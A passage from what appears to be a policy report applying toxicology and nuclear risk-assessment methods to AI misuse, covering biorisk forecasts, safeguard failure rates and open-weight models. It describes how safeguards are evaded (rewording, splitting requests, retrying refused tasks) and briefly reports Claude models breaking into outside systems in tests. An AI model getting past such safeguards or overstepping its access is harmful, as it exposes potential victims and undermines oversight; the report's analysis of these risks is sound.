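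The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions "at this time", but they think the results can still help to compare risks and set priorities. This is reasonable, but two of the nine results point downward partly because of how a language model reports its uncertainty, so the comparisons also need checking.

### Estimates of epidemic risk

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records to estimate the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. For each of 13 levels of AI capability, it then asked how their estimates would change if tests in early 2026 showed that AI had reached that level.

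The median expert estimate was initially 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The generalist forecasters gave similar estimates.

Half of non-experts making live virus would be much more alarming than a good test score, yet experts gave it the lower risk estimate. The difference is small and may be noise. The wording of the question could also explain it. Experts who are told that AI has passed a hard test by early 2026 may infer that AI is advancing quickly in general and add the risk from everything else it could then do. Their estimates may therefore not isolate the effect of the ability that the test measures.

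In the scenario where half of non-experts could make the virus, the experts estimated that two measures together would lower the risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent. AI companies would keep their models proprietary and stop users from getting around the safeguards, and companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar materials would be legally required to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

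AI met the virology condition almost at once. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect a model to match the top team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The institute thinks models have probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

If the experts' conditional answers were a good guide, estimates should then have moved toward 1.5 percent. A later survey by the same institute suggests that they did not. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people some months after the o3 result, including 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, for a slightly broader event that also counted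 outbreaks costing $1 trillion. The panel was different, and its members may have expected safeguards to hold, but the condition that was supposed to multiply the risk by five still seems to have had little effect on the estimates.

The survey's main purpose was to see how people reacted to the laboratory trial in which novices with AI models did no better than novices without them. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median estimate fell to 0.2 percent. No repeat of the original 13 questions appears to be public.

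Parry and colleagues also produced the closest thing yet to a dose-response curve for this hazard. They asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median estimate of annual risk was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of novices with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did, and 1.3 percent if 50 percent did. These points lie close to a straight line, with each additional ten percentage points of novice success adding about 0.2 percentage points of annual risk. The line gives a risk of about 0.2 percent when no novice succeeds, which makes sense because trained people and laboratory accidents can also cause outbreaks. The same forecasters predicted success rates of only 7 percent in a 2026 trial and 11 percent in 2030.

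### Righetti's model

The surveys show little of each expert's reasoning. Righetti (2025), of the policy research institute GovAI, sets out his reasoning in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, using a model with six parameters. The model covers only the danger that a lone attacker or very small group makes a known virus and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people.

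Righetti assumes that AI crosses two thresholds. The first is that, in a randomized trial, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make influenza virus within three months by ten percentage points. The second is that AI helps such people write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study.

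The table gives his central estimates without AI and with it. The last row multiplies the others.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those able to carry out an attack | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Share of those who try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
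| Annual chance of an attack | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

The last row adds up to about 0.8 percent without AI and 5.7 percent with it. Righetti gives an attack a 20 percent chance of becoming an epidemic, so the annual risk of an epidemic rises from about 0.16 to 1.1 percent. His own simulation gives 0.15 and 1.0 percent. After multiplying by the sixth parameter, the number of deaths in such an epidemic, expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year without AI to 14,000 with it.

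The largest change is among graduates, and only part of it comes from what AI can do. Righetti also doubles the share of people outside the PhD group who would try, reasoning that an easier crime attracts more people. Without that assumption, the result would be about 0.7 percent instead of 1.1. Nearly half of the increase therefore depends on a guess about motives that no test of a model could check. Righetti lists the rate of attempted attacks among his weakest parameters. Some specialists told him that the number of people in the United States who intend to use ricin, a poison, is more than 30 times what public records imply.

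His 90 percent ranges are accordingly wide, from 0.02 to 1.4 percent without AI and from 0.15 to 13 percent with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and reached medians of 0.1 and 0.6 percent. They had first read a draft with his numbers, as he acknowledges, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Some reviewers' 90 percent ranges for the same parameter didn't overlap.

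### Which conditions models have met

| Study | Assumed capability | Estimated effect | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, pilot | Solves the whole of Cybench | One stage succeeds 40–65% of the time, up from 25% | Very probably |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Matches top virologists on the troubleshooting test | Annual epidemic risk of 1.5%, up from 0.3% | Yes, by April 2025 |
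| Forecasting Research Institute | Half of non-experts can make influenza virus | 1.25%, up from 0.3% | No public evidence |
| Righetti | Ten more graduates in 100 can make the virus, with satisfactory attack plans | 1.0%, up from 0.15% | No public evidence |

The Cybench entry is an inference. The hardest puzzle in the pilot took the fastest human team five and a half hours, and models have since completed UK AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours. The public laboratory trial relevant to the last two entries used models from mid-2025 and a shorter set of tasks, so it doesn't establish what 2026 models would do.

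Models have thus met the conditions that involve written or computer-based tests, but nobody has shown that they meet the ones that involve physical work. This is a problem for the method because once a model solves every task in a benchmark, the curve gives the same estimate for that model and any stronger one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), whose authors include SaferAI staff and which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, lists this saturation among the field's main difficulties. It recommends tests built around particular attack scenarios and describes elicitation as partly a way to compensate for the weaknesses of existing tests.

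More trials comparing people with and without AI would reduce the guesswork, as the SaferAI pilot concluded. But Murray and colleagues point out in the nine-scenario study that such trials measure only existing models, and that some would be impossible, such as a realistic trial with state spies. A curve tied to a benchmark can at least provide an estimate for next year's model, as long as the benchmark remains useful.

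### Comparison with low-dose extrapolation

Toxicologists also can't verify their estimates at the exposure levels that matter most. At 1 ppb, the benzene models that EPA reviewed differ by a factor of about 300,000. The AI forecasts don't obviously vary more. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200.

The two kinds of disagreement have different sources, however. Benzene curves had to roughly fit the deaths recorded at high exposures, and EPA had a published default for extending them to low exposures. Observed outcomes don't constrain the AI curves at any level of capability, so experts supply the whole curve, including its slope, and no agency has a default rule for what a benchmark score implies about harm.

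Cyber estimates can be based partly on data from real attacks, because criminals attack companies every day. But these data are incomplete, since victims often don't disclose attacks and attackers don't publish their failures. Jackson and colleagues also expect records of attacks made without AI, which provide the baseline, to become harder to find as criminals adopt it. For biology, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that tacit laboratory skill and variable data make it hard to set any credible baseline.

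The absence of deliberate epidemics sets an upper limit on their annual probability. Fifty years without one would make a probability above about 6 percent unlikely, but would fit 0.15 percent and 1.0 percent almost equally well. Another ten years without one would barely help distinguish between estimates like these. The chance of such a decade would be 86 percent if the annual risk were 1.5 percent, and 97 percent if it were 0.3 percent.

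### Whether experts are any good at this

The laboratory trial is a rare case where predictions can be compared with a result. Only 5 to 7 percent of novices completed the core tasks, with or without AI. The median virologist had predicted 30 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The median superforecaster had predicted 8 and 16 percent, which was much closer but still overestimated how much AI would help. Only 17 virologists made predictions, so the gap between the groups could be due to chance. If it is real, knowing the laboratory work well does not make someone the best judge of how novices will perform.

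Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier forecasting tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did. If an assessor uses the median of a panel's estimates, the result therefore depends partly on how many superforecasters and specialists the assessor invites.

Forecasters expected models to pass the virology test years later than the models did, and to help novices in the laboratory more than they did. These errors push an estimate of total risk in opposite directions, so they may partly cancel, but only by luck.

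Before any of these results came in, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called the existing studies nascent and often speculative, and found no immediate risk from the models of that time. Larger panels would answer some of the criticism by making median estimates more stable, but they can't supply evidence that none of the experts has. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds, and asked how severe the harm from each of many risks might be over five years.

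### The case for making the estimates anyway

Jackson and colleagues accept that nobody can validate a risk model without outcomes to test it against. But they argue that waiting for those outcomes would defeat the purpose, and that decision-makers need reasonable guidance more than perfect prediction. They suggest checking whether a conclusion still holds when the inputs change, and comparing several models with different assumptions. Even if two models give different estimates of the total damage, the same precaution might reduce it most in both, which is enough for many decisions.

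These checks can expose a fragile conclusion, but they can't detect a mistake that all the risk models share. Most current risk models, for example, treat their parameters as independent. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so multiplying separate probabilities can understate the chance of doing both. SaferAI ties every part to benchmark scores, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Totals across scenarios are also likely to be too low, because researchers can only add up the attacks they thought to include.

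A better defense is that explicit numbers help people see where they disagree. The SaferAI pilot traced most of the spread in its estimates to one question that researchers can investigate, whether puzzles resemble real criminal work. Righetti's table lets a reader reject the assumption about motives and see what remains of the estimate. An elicited median is easier to correct when it is published with the assumptions and estimates behind it. Quoting the median alone would present a guess as a measurement, which was Marshall's fear about OSHA.

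The parts can also be tested separately, which Jackson and colleagues call partial validation. The laboratory trial was in effect an example. It tested one link in the chain by checking whether AI helps novices with the work, and most forecasters lowered their estimates of that link. Similar trials could test other links, such as malware development, without waiting for a catastrophe.

The SaferAI estimates assume that attackers have full use of the model. Murray and colleagues left out the chance that safeguards would stop attackers because determined people could still get around the safeguards of 2025. The epidemic forecasters, by contrast, estimated that safeguards and DNA screening would remove most of the added risk. People's actual access to a model's dangerous abilities could therefore matter as much as the slope of the curve.

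## Exposure assessment for deployed models

The exposure assessment step deals with access. EPA's *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019) defines exposure as contact between an agent and the outer surface of a person's body for a particular length of time. An assessor traces a chemical from its source, along a pathway such as air or groundwater, to the route by which it enters the body. The assessor then estimates its concentration, how often and how long people are in contact with it, and how many people are exposed.

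For breathing, the basic calculation is short:

intake = concentration in the air × volume of air breathed

Air with 1 ppm of benzene holds about 3.2 milligrams per cubic meter, so someone who breathes 20 cubic meters of it in a day inhales about 64 milligrams. Assessors can measure exposure with a monitor that people wear, estimate it from data on people's surroundings and habits, or infer it from levels in their blood. EPA tells assessors to match the measure of exposure to the one in the dose-response data. A dose-response curve based on blood levels is hard to use if the assessor has only measured the air.

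### Users and victims

Most of these parts have a counterpart when a chatbot harms the person using it. They fit misuse much less well.

| | Benzene at work | A chatbot that harms its user | A model that helps an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Leaking equipment | The model | The model |
| Pathway | Workshop air | An app or website | The attacker |
| Route | Breathing | Conversation | Malware, fraud or a virus |
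| Concentration | Parts per million | Share of replies that could do harm | No clear counterpart |
| Duration | Years on the job | Minutes a day, for months | One success may be enough |
| People exposed | Workers | Users | Mostly people who never used the model |

If 2 percent of a chatbot's replies encourage a user's bad ideas and the user reads 30 replies a day, the user sees about 18 such replies a month. This is the same kind of calculation as the one for benzene. The raw data can be much better for chatbots because a company can log every message, while researchers had to reconstruct the Ohio rubber workers' benzene exposure.

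In misuse, the exposure pathway involves a person who chooses whom to harm. The victims of a ransomware attack may never have used an AI model, and they can't protect themselves by avoiding one. The assessor therefore needs to estimate how many people both want to attack and can get a model that would help them. The assessor also needs to estimate how exposed everyone else is to the attack itself, which depends on factors such as whether their software is patched or whether they are immune to a virus. The total number of users has little bearing on either estimate, since one capable attacker may be enough to cause the harm.

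Some people are exposed even though they don't use the model and nobody is targeting them. If an employer ranks job applicants with AI software, as in Bogen's example, those applicants don't appear in any count of the model's users.

### Counting the users of public services

People can access a frontier model in four ways: by using a public service, downloading the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), working at the developer, or stealing the weights. Access through public services is the easiest to count.

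OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that the figure may include some people more than once. According to a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, OpenAI counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookies. Someone who has two accounts, or who clears their cookies and comes back, can be counted as two users under this method. It isn't clear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

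The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's app had reached one billion monthly users by June, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). This estimate and OpenAI's figure cover different periods and different ways of using the service, so the comparison is rough, but OpenAI's figure is probably about the right size.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires search engines to publish their average monthly users at least every six months, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search features in the six months to September 30, 2026, up about 17 percent from 159.1 million in the previous six months. Neither figure includes people who use ChatGPT without its search features.

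None of these counts fits the dose-response evidence. Fang and colleagues related loneliness to minutes of use per day, which a count of monthly users doesn't measure. Average minutes per day would not be enough either. EPA lets assessors estimate exposure for people at the 90th percentile or above, because a typical person's exposure can look harmless when a heavy user's doesn't. Making that estimate for ChatGPT requires knowing how use is distributed across people, and the complete records are in OpenAI's logs.

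### What developers publish about use and misuse

OpenAI does publish some statistics from those logs. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses aggregated data on individual plans, from free to the most expensive, and finds that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time. Outsiders can study these statistics but can't check them against the underlying conversations.

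Data on individual plans also leave out a large part of the business. OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI* reported earlier in 2026 that business customers brought in more than 40 percent of revenue. Other companies' software was sending and receiving more than 15 billion tokens a minute through OpenAI's programming interface, or about 22 trillion a day. Token counts measure the volume of text but not how many people it affects, since the same number of tokens could be used for a programmer's test or a decision about somebody's loan.

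Published information on misuse is harder still to turn into an exposure estimate. Anthropic's reports describe operations that the company found and stopped, and they are useful as case studies. But the number of cases a company finds depends on two things:

detected misuse = actual misuse × share that the company detects

If detected cases double, misuse may have doubled or the company may have become better at finding it. Counts of banned accounts have the same problem, and one person can hold many accounts.

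An auditor could estimate the share of misuse that goes undetected by hiring people to misuse the service and seeing how many the company catches. If the company caught 40 of 100 testers and found 200 real cases in the same period, there were probably around 500 real cases in total. The estimate would be too low if real attackers hide better than testers do, which seems likely for the most dangerous ones. It could also miss kinds of misuse that nobody is looking for. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

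### Safeguards as exposure controls

Factories limit exposure to benzene with sealed equipment and ventilation. Similarly, AI developers filter inputs and outputs, train models to refuse dangerous requests, monitor for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. These controls reduce people's access to the model's abilities without removing those abilities, so they belong in exposure assessment.

A percentage describes the effect of ventilation better than the effect of a model's safeguards. If ventilation removes 99 percent of the benzene in a room, the workers breathe about 1 percent of what they did before. A safeguard that blocks 99 percent of harmful requests in testing may not reduce exposure by the same proportion, because attackers will search for requests it misses.

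An average can mislead badly. For example, a developer might test its safeguards with a large set of dangerous requests, most of them blunt.

| Type of request | Share of the test | Share that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 90% | 0.1% |
| Reworded to sound harmless | 9% | 1% |
| Split into innocent-looking parts | 1% | 20% |

The average failure rate, weighted by each share of the test, is 0.38 percent. The developer could truthfully report that its safeguards stop more than 99.6 percent of dangerous requests. An attacker who has learned to split up the request faces a failure rate of 20 percent, about 50 times the average, and can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 89 percent.

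Monitoring helps because it limits the number of attempts. Let s be the chance that any one attempt gets through, and d the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker banned. An attacker who keeps trying until one of these happens succeeds with probability

s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × d)

With s at 20 percent and d at 50 percent, the attacker's chance of success is one in three. This is much lower than 89 percent, but the improvement lasts only until the attacker opens a new account. With no monitoring, d is zero and a patient attacker eventually succeeds, however small s is.

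For misuse, the more informative figures are how often safeguards fail against the best known attack, how much skill and time it takes to find that attack, and how quickly the developer notices and blocks it. The average failure rate is still useful for estimating harm to ordinary users, who mostly aren't trying to get around safeguards. The forecasters who expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk of an epidemic assumed that users couldn't get around them, which is hard to achieve.

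### Downloadable weights

Publishing a model's weights removes most of these controls and is the case in which d is zero. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that filters, monitoring and bans all require control over access, which a developer loses once people run the model on their own machines. The model's training to refuse remains, but people with the weights can often undo it easily. When one such model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times until it complied.

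Another model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was even less restrictive. SaferAI gave it offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible military uses, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Once a model's weights are published, the developer's computing capacity also no longer limits exposure. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot still planned to publish the weights that month so that other organizations could run the model on their own computers.

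How much danger downloadable models add depends on how far they trail the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI collects two of its estimates of this lag in *Open-weight models*. Raschka (2026) made the more recent one in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding when a public closed model first matched the best downloadable model's score.

| Estimate | Ability tested | Months behind |
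|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 |

Raschka puts China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it has grown because no better downloadable model has appeared since. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

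The estimated gap between downloadable and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates may understate the gap. Even the longest estimate is under a year, which is less time than most agencies would need to write a rule.

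AISI treats the gap between the best closed models and downloadable models that match them as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders can use the closed models to find and fix flaws before everyone has an equally capable model without safeguards. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A gap of four to seven months would have put the release of matching downloadable models between August and November, although AISI cautions that its measurements can't be used to predict whether later models will repeat those jumps.

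Publishing a security fix can endanger users who have not yet received it. In a study that Epoch AI published in October, GLM-5.3 used published fixes for the Firefox browser to work out how to attack such users. It produced working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

A developer that finds a serious problem in a closed model can add a filter or withdraw the model. Similarly, OSHA tightened its benzene limit after new evidence emerged, and workplace exposures then fell. But nobody can recall model weights that people have copied. If researchers discover in 2028 that a model whose weights were published in 2026 can do something dangerous, the copies will still exist, and people may by then have better tools to use with them. An exposure assessment made before a developer releases the weights therefore has to cover every later use, including uses that nobody has tested.

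The same properties make these models valuable. AISI lists private use with no data going back to the developer, freedom to adapt the model, a version that no company can change or discontinue, and safety research that requires access to the weights. Private use also makes exposure hard to measure. Companies that host downloadable models for customers can count the text they process, and websites can count downloads, but a downloaded model may be abandoned after an experiment or copied privately a thousand times.

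### Use inside the developer, and theft

A model can expose people to danger before its developer releases it. Two of the Claude models that broke into outside systems during Anthropic's tests were not yet available to customers. Internal use also makes the gap between closed and downloadable models longer than it looks because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may reach a given score privately well before they release a model that achieves it.

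The developer can measure this kind of exposure in detail. It can count a new model's runs and the employees and automated agents with access to it, and check which permissions each run had. For loss of control, the most useful number would probably be how many runs combined an instruction to attack with a live internet connection, the conditions behind Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts suggests that a developer could produce such a count. Outsiders would need the same records to verify it.

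Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have the model without the developer's safeguards, and without waiting for downloadable models to catch up. A chemical assessor would treat this as a possible spill and estimate the chance that the container fails. The developer can count the people and machines that can reach the weights, the intrusions it has detected, and how often hired testers get in, but not the thefts it never noticed. Thieves may keep a stolen model to themselves, so fewer people would have it than if the developer had published it, but anyone able to steal it is likely to be more capable than the average user.

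### What an agency could obtain today

The European Commission is in the strongest position to assess exposure to public services. On August 31, 2026, it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first time it had applied the EU's strictest digital safety rules to an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The designation applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission relied on the figure OpenAI had declared, 159.1 million users (PPC Land, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

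OpenAI has until the end of December to comply. According to Euronext, it must assess and reduce risks, including those to minors, to users' physical and mental wellbeing and to public security, and the Commission gains powers to investigate how the service works. Fernandez (2026), in *ChatGPT is now a very large online search engine in the EU*, adds that the company must be audited independently every year and share data with the Commission and approved researchers, with fines of up to 6 percent of global revenue for breaking the rules. The distribution of daily use is an obvious request, since anyone assessing loneliness or dependence would need it.

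These duties depend on a service having many users. They do little to help with a small group of attackers, private copies of downloaded weights, or a model that only its developer's staff can use.

A US agency can read the European user counts and OpenAI's published statistics without anyone's permission. It can also download open models and test them itself, which is cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison.

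The agency would have to ask the developers for nearly everything else, or find a statute that lets it demand the information. It would need hours of use by age group, the best known ways around each safeguard, the results of planted misuse tests, and the number of internal runs with internet access. Officials who have access to a model before release can test what it can do, but they can't get any of these figures that way. Hosting companies could report how much they run each downloadable model, but nobody knows how many private copies exist.

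## Federal risk methods that need no dose

Some federal agencies estimate risks without using a dose. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has to judge the chance of accidents that have never happened. It uses probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a chain of events and multiplies their probabilities. Measuring people's exposure wouldn't help, because the exposure comes only after the accident. The SaferAI models of cyberattacks multiply probabilities in the same way.

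### The Reactor Safety Study

NASA and aircraft manufacturers developed the diagrams behind the method. American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that nuclear engineers at first used them only to compare designs, because they had too little data to estimate overall probabilities reliably. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, wanted to do more than compare designs. It promoted nuclear power, and NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the agency's historian, reports that some officials hoped to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters. In 1972 MIT professor Norman Rasmussen began directing a study that took about 60 people three years and produced NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

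Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. The first, the event tree, starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. The team's simplified example has four systems (electric power, emergency cooling, removal of radioactive material and the containment building), which gives 16 sequences. Many make no sense, because nothing else can run if the power fails, and removing those leaves seven.

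A fault tree works backward from the failure of one system to its causes. For example, a plant's safety systems lose power if either the alternating current or the direct current fails, so their probabilities add. If each is 0.001, the total is about 0.002. Alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail, so those probabilities multiply. Engineers continue down the tree until they reach parts, such as valves and pumps, that have failed often enough to have failure statistics.

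A small event tree with invented numbers shows how the pieces combine. Suppose a large pipe breaks on average once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. Power then fails with probability 0.002. If power holds, emergency cooling fails with probability 0.01. Either failure melts the fuel. The containment building then fails early half the time if the power is out, and a tenth of the time if the power is on.

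| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Power fails, fuel melts, building fails early | 0.0001 × 0.002 × 0.5 | 1 in 10 million |
| Power holds, cooling fails, fuel melts, building fails early | 0.0001 × 0.998 × 0.01 × 0.1 | About 1 in 10 million |

The total is about 1 in 5 million. Power failure is a fifth as likely as cooling failure but contributes just as much to the total, because it disables several defenses at once. That comparison holds even if pipes break ten times as often as assumed, since the same error affects both rows.

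The real study examined thousands of sequences. Reactors had run for too few years to supply most of the failure rates, so the team took many from conventional power stations and chemical plants. Most of these rates were uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100. The team estimated a 1 in 20,000 chance per year that a given reactor's core would melt, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors it expected by about 1980. It estimated that most meltdowns would kill nobody in the short term. It put the chance that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would quickly kill 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, the same as for a meteorite. The team thought its accident probabilities were accurate to within about a factor of five.

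### The 1978 review and Three Mile Island

Critics attacked these figures, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but couldn't tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low. They were certain that the study had "greatly understated" its margin of error.

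One reason was how Rasmussen's team treated failures with a common cause. Suppose an earthquake gives each of two safety systems a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance of losing both is one in a million if the failures are independent, and one in a thousand if they always occur together. The team had no data to choose between these, so it took the geometric mean, about 3 in 100,000. Lewis and colleagues called this method incorrect, since an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once. They added that the team had forgotten to count the pairs of systems that could fail, of which there are 45 in a plant with ten systems.

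The reviewers also thought that no event tree could be complete in a mathematical sense. Analysts can only try to show, with reasonable assurance, that whatever they left out is small.

Science Applications, Inc., a contractor that had worked on the original study, went further on the size of the error. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's central estimate was most likely 12 times too high and the error bars 13 times too narrow. The company had an interest in showing that reactors were safer than the study had found, but its admission about the error bars supports the reviewers.

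In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Hendrie (1979), the agency's chairman, told Congress that the NRC no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable, but that it supported wider use of the method. The NRC told its staff that they could use the method to compare accident sequences or designs, but shouldn't use it to estimate the absolute probability of a system's failure without adequate data.

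Two months later, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Coolant escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and operators made the loss worse. Rasmussen's team had identified both small leaks and human error as major contributors to the risk, and the Lewis group had complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. The accident therefore supported the study's list of dangers, but it cast some doubt on the study's probabilities. At the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, even 500 reactor-years of operation would carry only a 2.5 percent chance of a meltdown, although one event is weak evidence that the estimate was too low.

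Commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment, and the method slowly recovered its standing. In its 2011 history, NRC attributes this partly to a change in analysts' purpose, from proving that reactors were safe to making them safer. NRC (1995) later adopted a policy of using the method more widely to complement its fixed engineering rules.

### A numerical goal for reactors

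In 1986 the NRC set goals for analysts to compare their estimates against. Under these goals, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person living nearby, should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from a plant's operation, for the area's population, should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes of cancer. The goals were policy, not regulation, but they influenced later rules.

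The Reactor Safety Study put an American's chance of dying in any accident at about 1 in 1,600 per year, so the first goal would allow about 1 in 1.6 million. It put the chance of prompt death for someone living near a reactor at 1 in 5 billion, about 3,000 times lower than the goal allows. Even if that estimate were 100 times too low, the risk would still meet the goal. A very uncertain estimate can support a decision if it is far enough from the threshold, which is one reason to set the threshold before arguing about the estimate.

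### Attackers who choose

Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of its calculations because nobody had a comprehensive method for estimating its probability, but in the same passage it concluded that the probability of successful sabotage appeared low. Lewis and colleagues, who criticized much else in the study, thought the team was right to leave sabotage out. According to NRC, the reactor safety goals also exclude safeguards, which include protection against sabotage.

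The Department of Homeland Security tried to calculate the risk of deliberate attacks. A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments of biological threats, and in 2006 the department completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment, which covered 28 biological agents. Analysts built an event tree whose branches included the terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use and where to release it. Experts supplied probabilities for these branches, and a computer combined them with casualty estimates to rank the agents.

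In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council objected to this use of probabilities because terrorists, unlike mechanical parts, can see a country's defenses and plan around them. The committee wanted analysts to model attackers as pursuing their own goals, so that attackers' choices would be results of the analysis instead of fixed numbers entered at the start. It advised the department to correct the assessment's problems before basing decisions on it.

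The size of the error is easy to see in an invented case. Suppose an attack with agent A would kill 500 people on average and an attack with agent B would kill 300. Experts think attackers would choose A 80 percent of the time, so the expected toll of an attack is

0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 300 = 460 deaths

The government then buys a vaccine that reduces A's toll to 50. If the attackers' choices stay the same, the expected toll falls to 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 300 = 100, a reduction of 78 percent. If the attackers notice the vaccine and all switch to B, the toll is 300, a reduction of only 35 percent. Assuming fixed choices can also understate the vaccine's benefit, because a good defense may deter some people from attacking.

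Analysts can make the same mistake with AI misuse. If a developer blocks dangerous biology questions, some attackers will move to a downloadable model, and an assessment that holds their choice of model constant will overstate how much the block reduces risk. But modeling attackers as perfect planners also has problems, since the analyst must guess what they want and know, and real attackers often blunder. A reasonable compromise is to keep the event tree and ask the experts for new probabilities under each defense the agency is considering.

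A 2022 federal law required an assessment of global catastrophic risks, and RAND, a research organization, produced one for the Department of Homeland Security in 2024. It covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. Geological and astronomical records give some basis for estimating how often eruptions and impacts occur. RAND found no comparable basis for AI and gave no probability of an AI catastrophe. It treated AI largely as something that could worsen other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. An assessor taking this approach would estimate how much AI changes each existing risk, as the epidemic forecasters did, rather than seek a single figure for AI as a whole.

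### What AI lacks that reactors had

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, think the nuclear method can still work if assessors accept less precision. Assessors list hazards by systematically reviewing a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its tools and access allow it to do. They then trace how each hazard could lead to harm in society. For each pathway, they choose bands of likelihood and severity, often an order of magnitude wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

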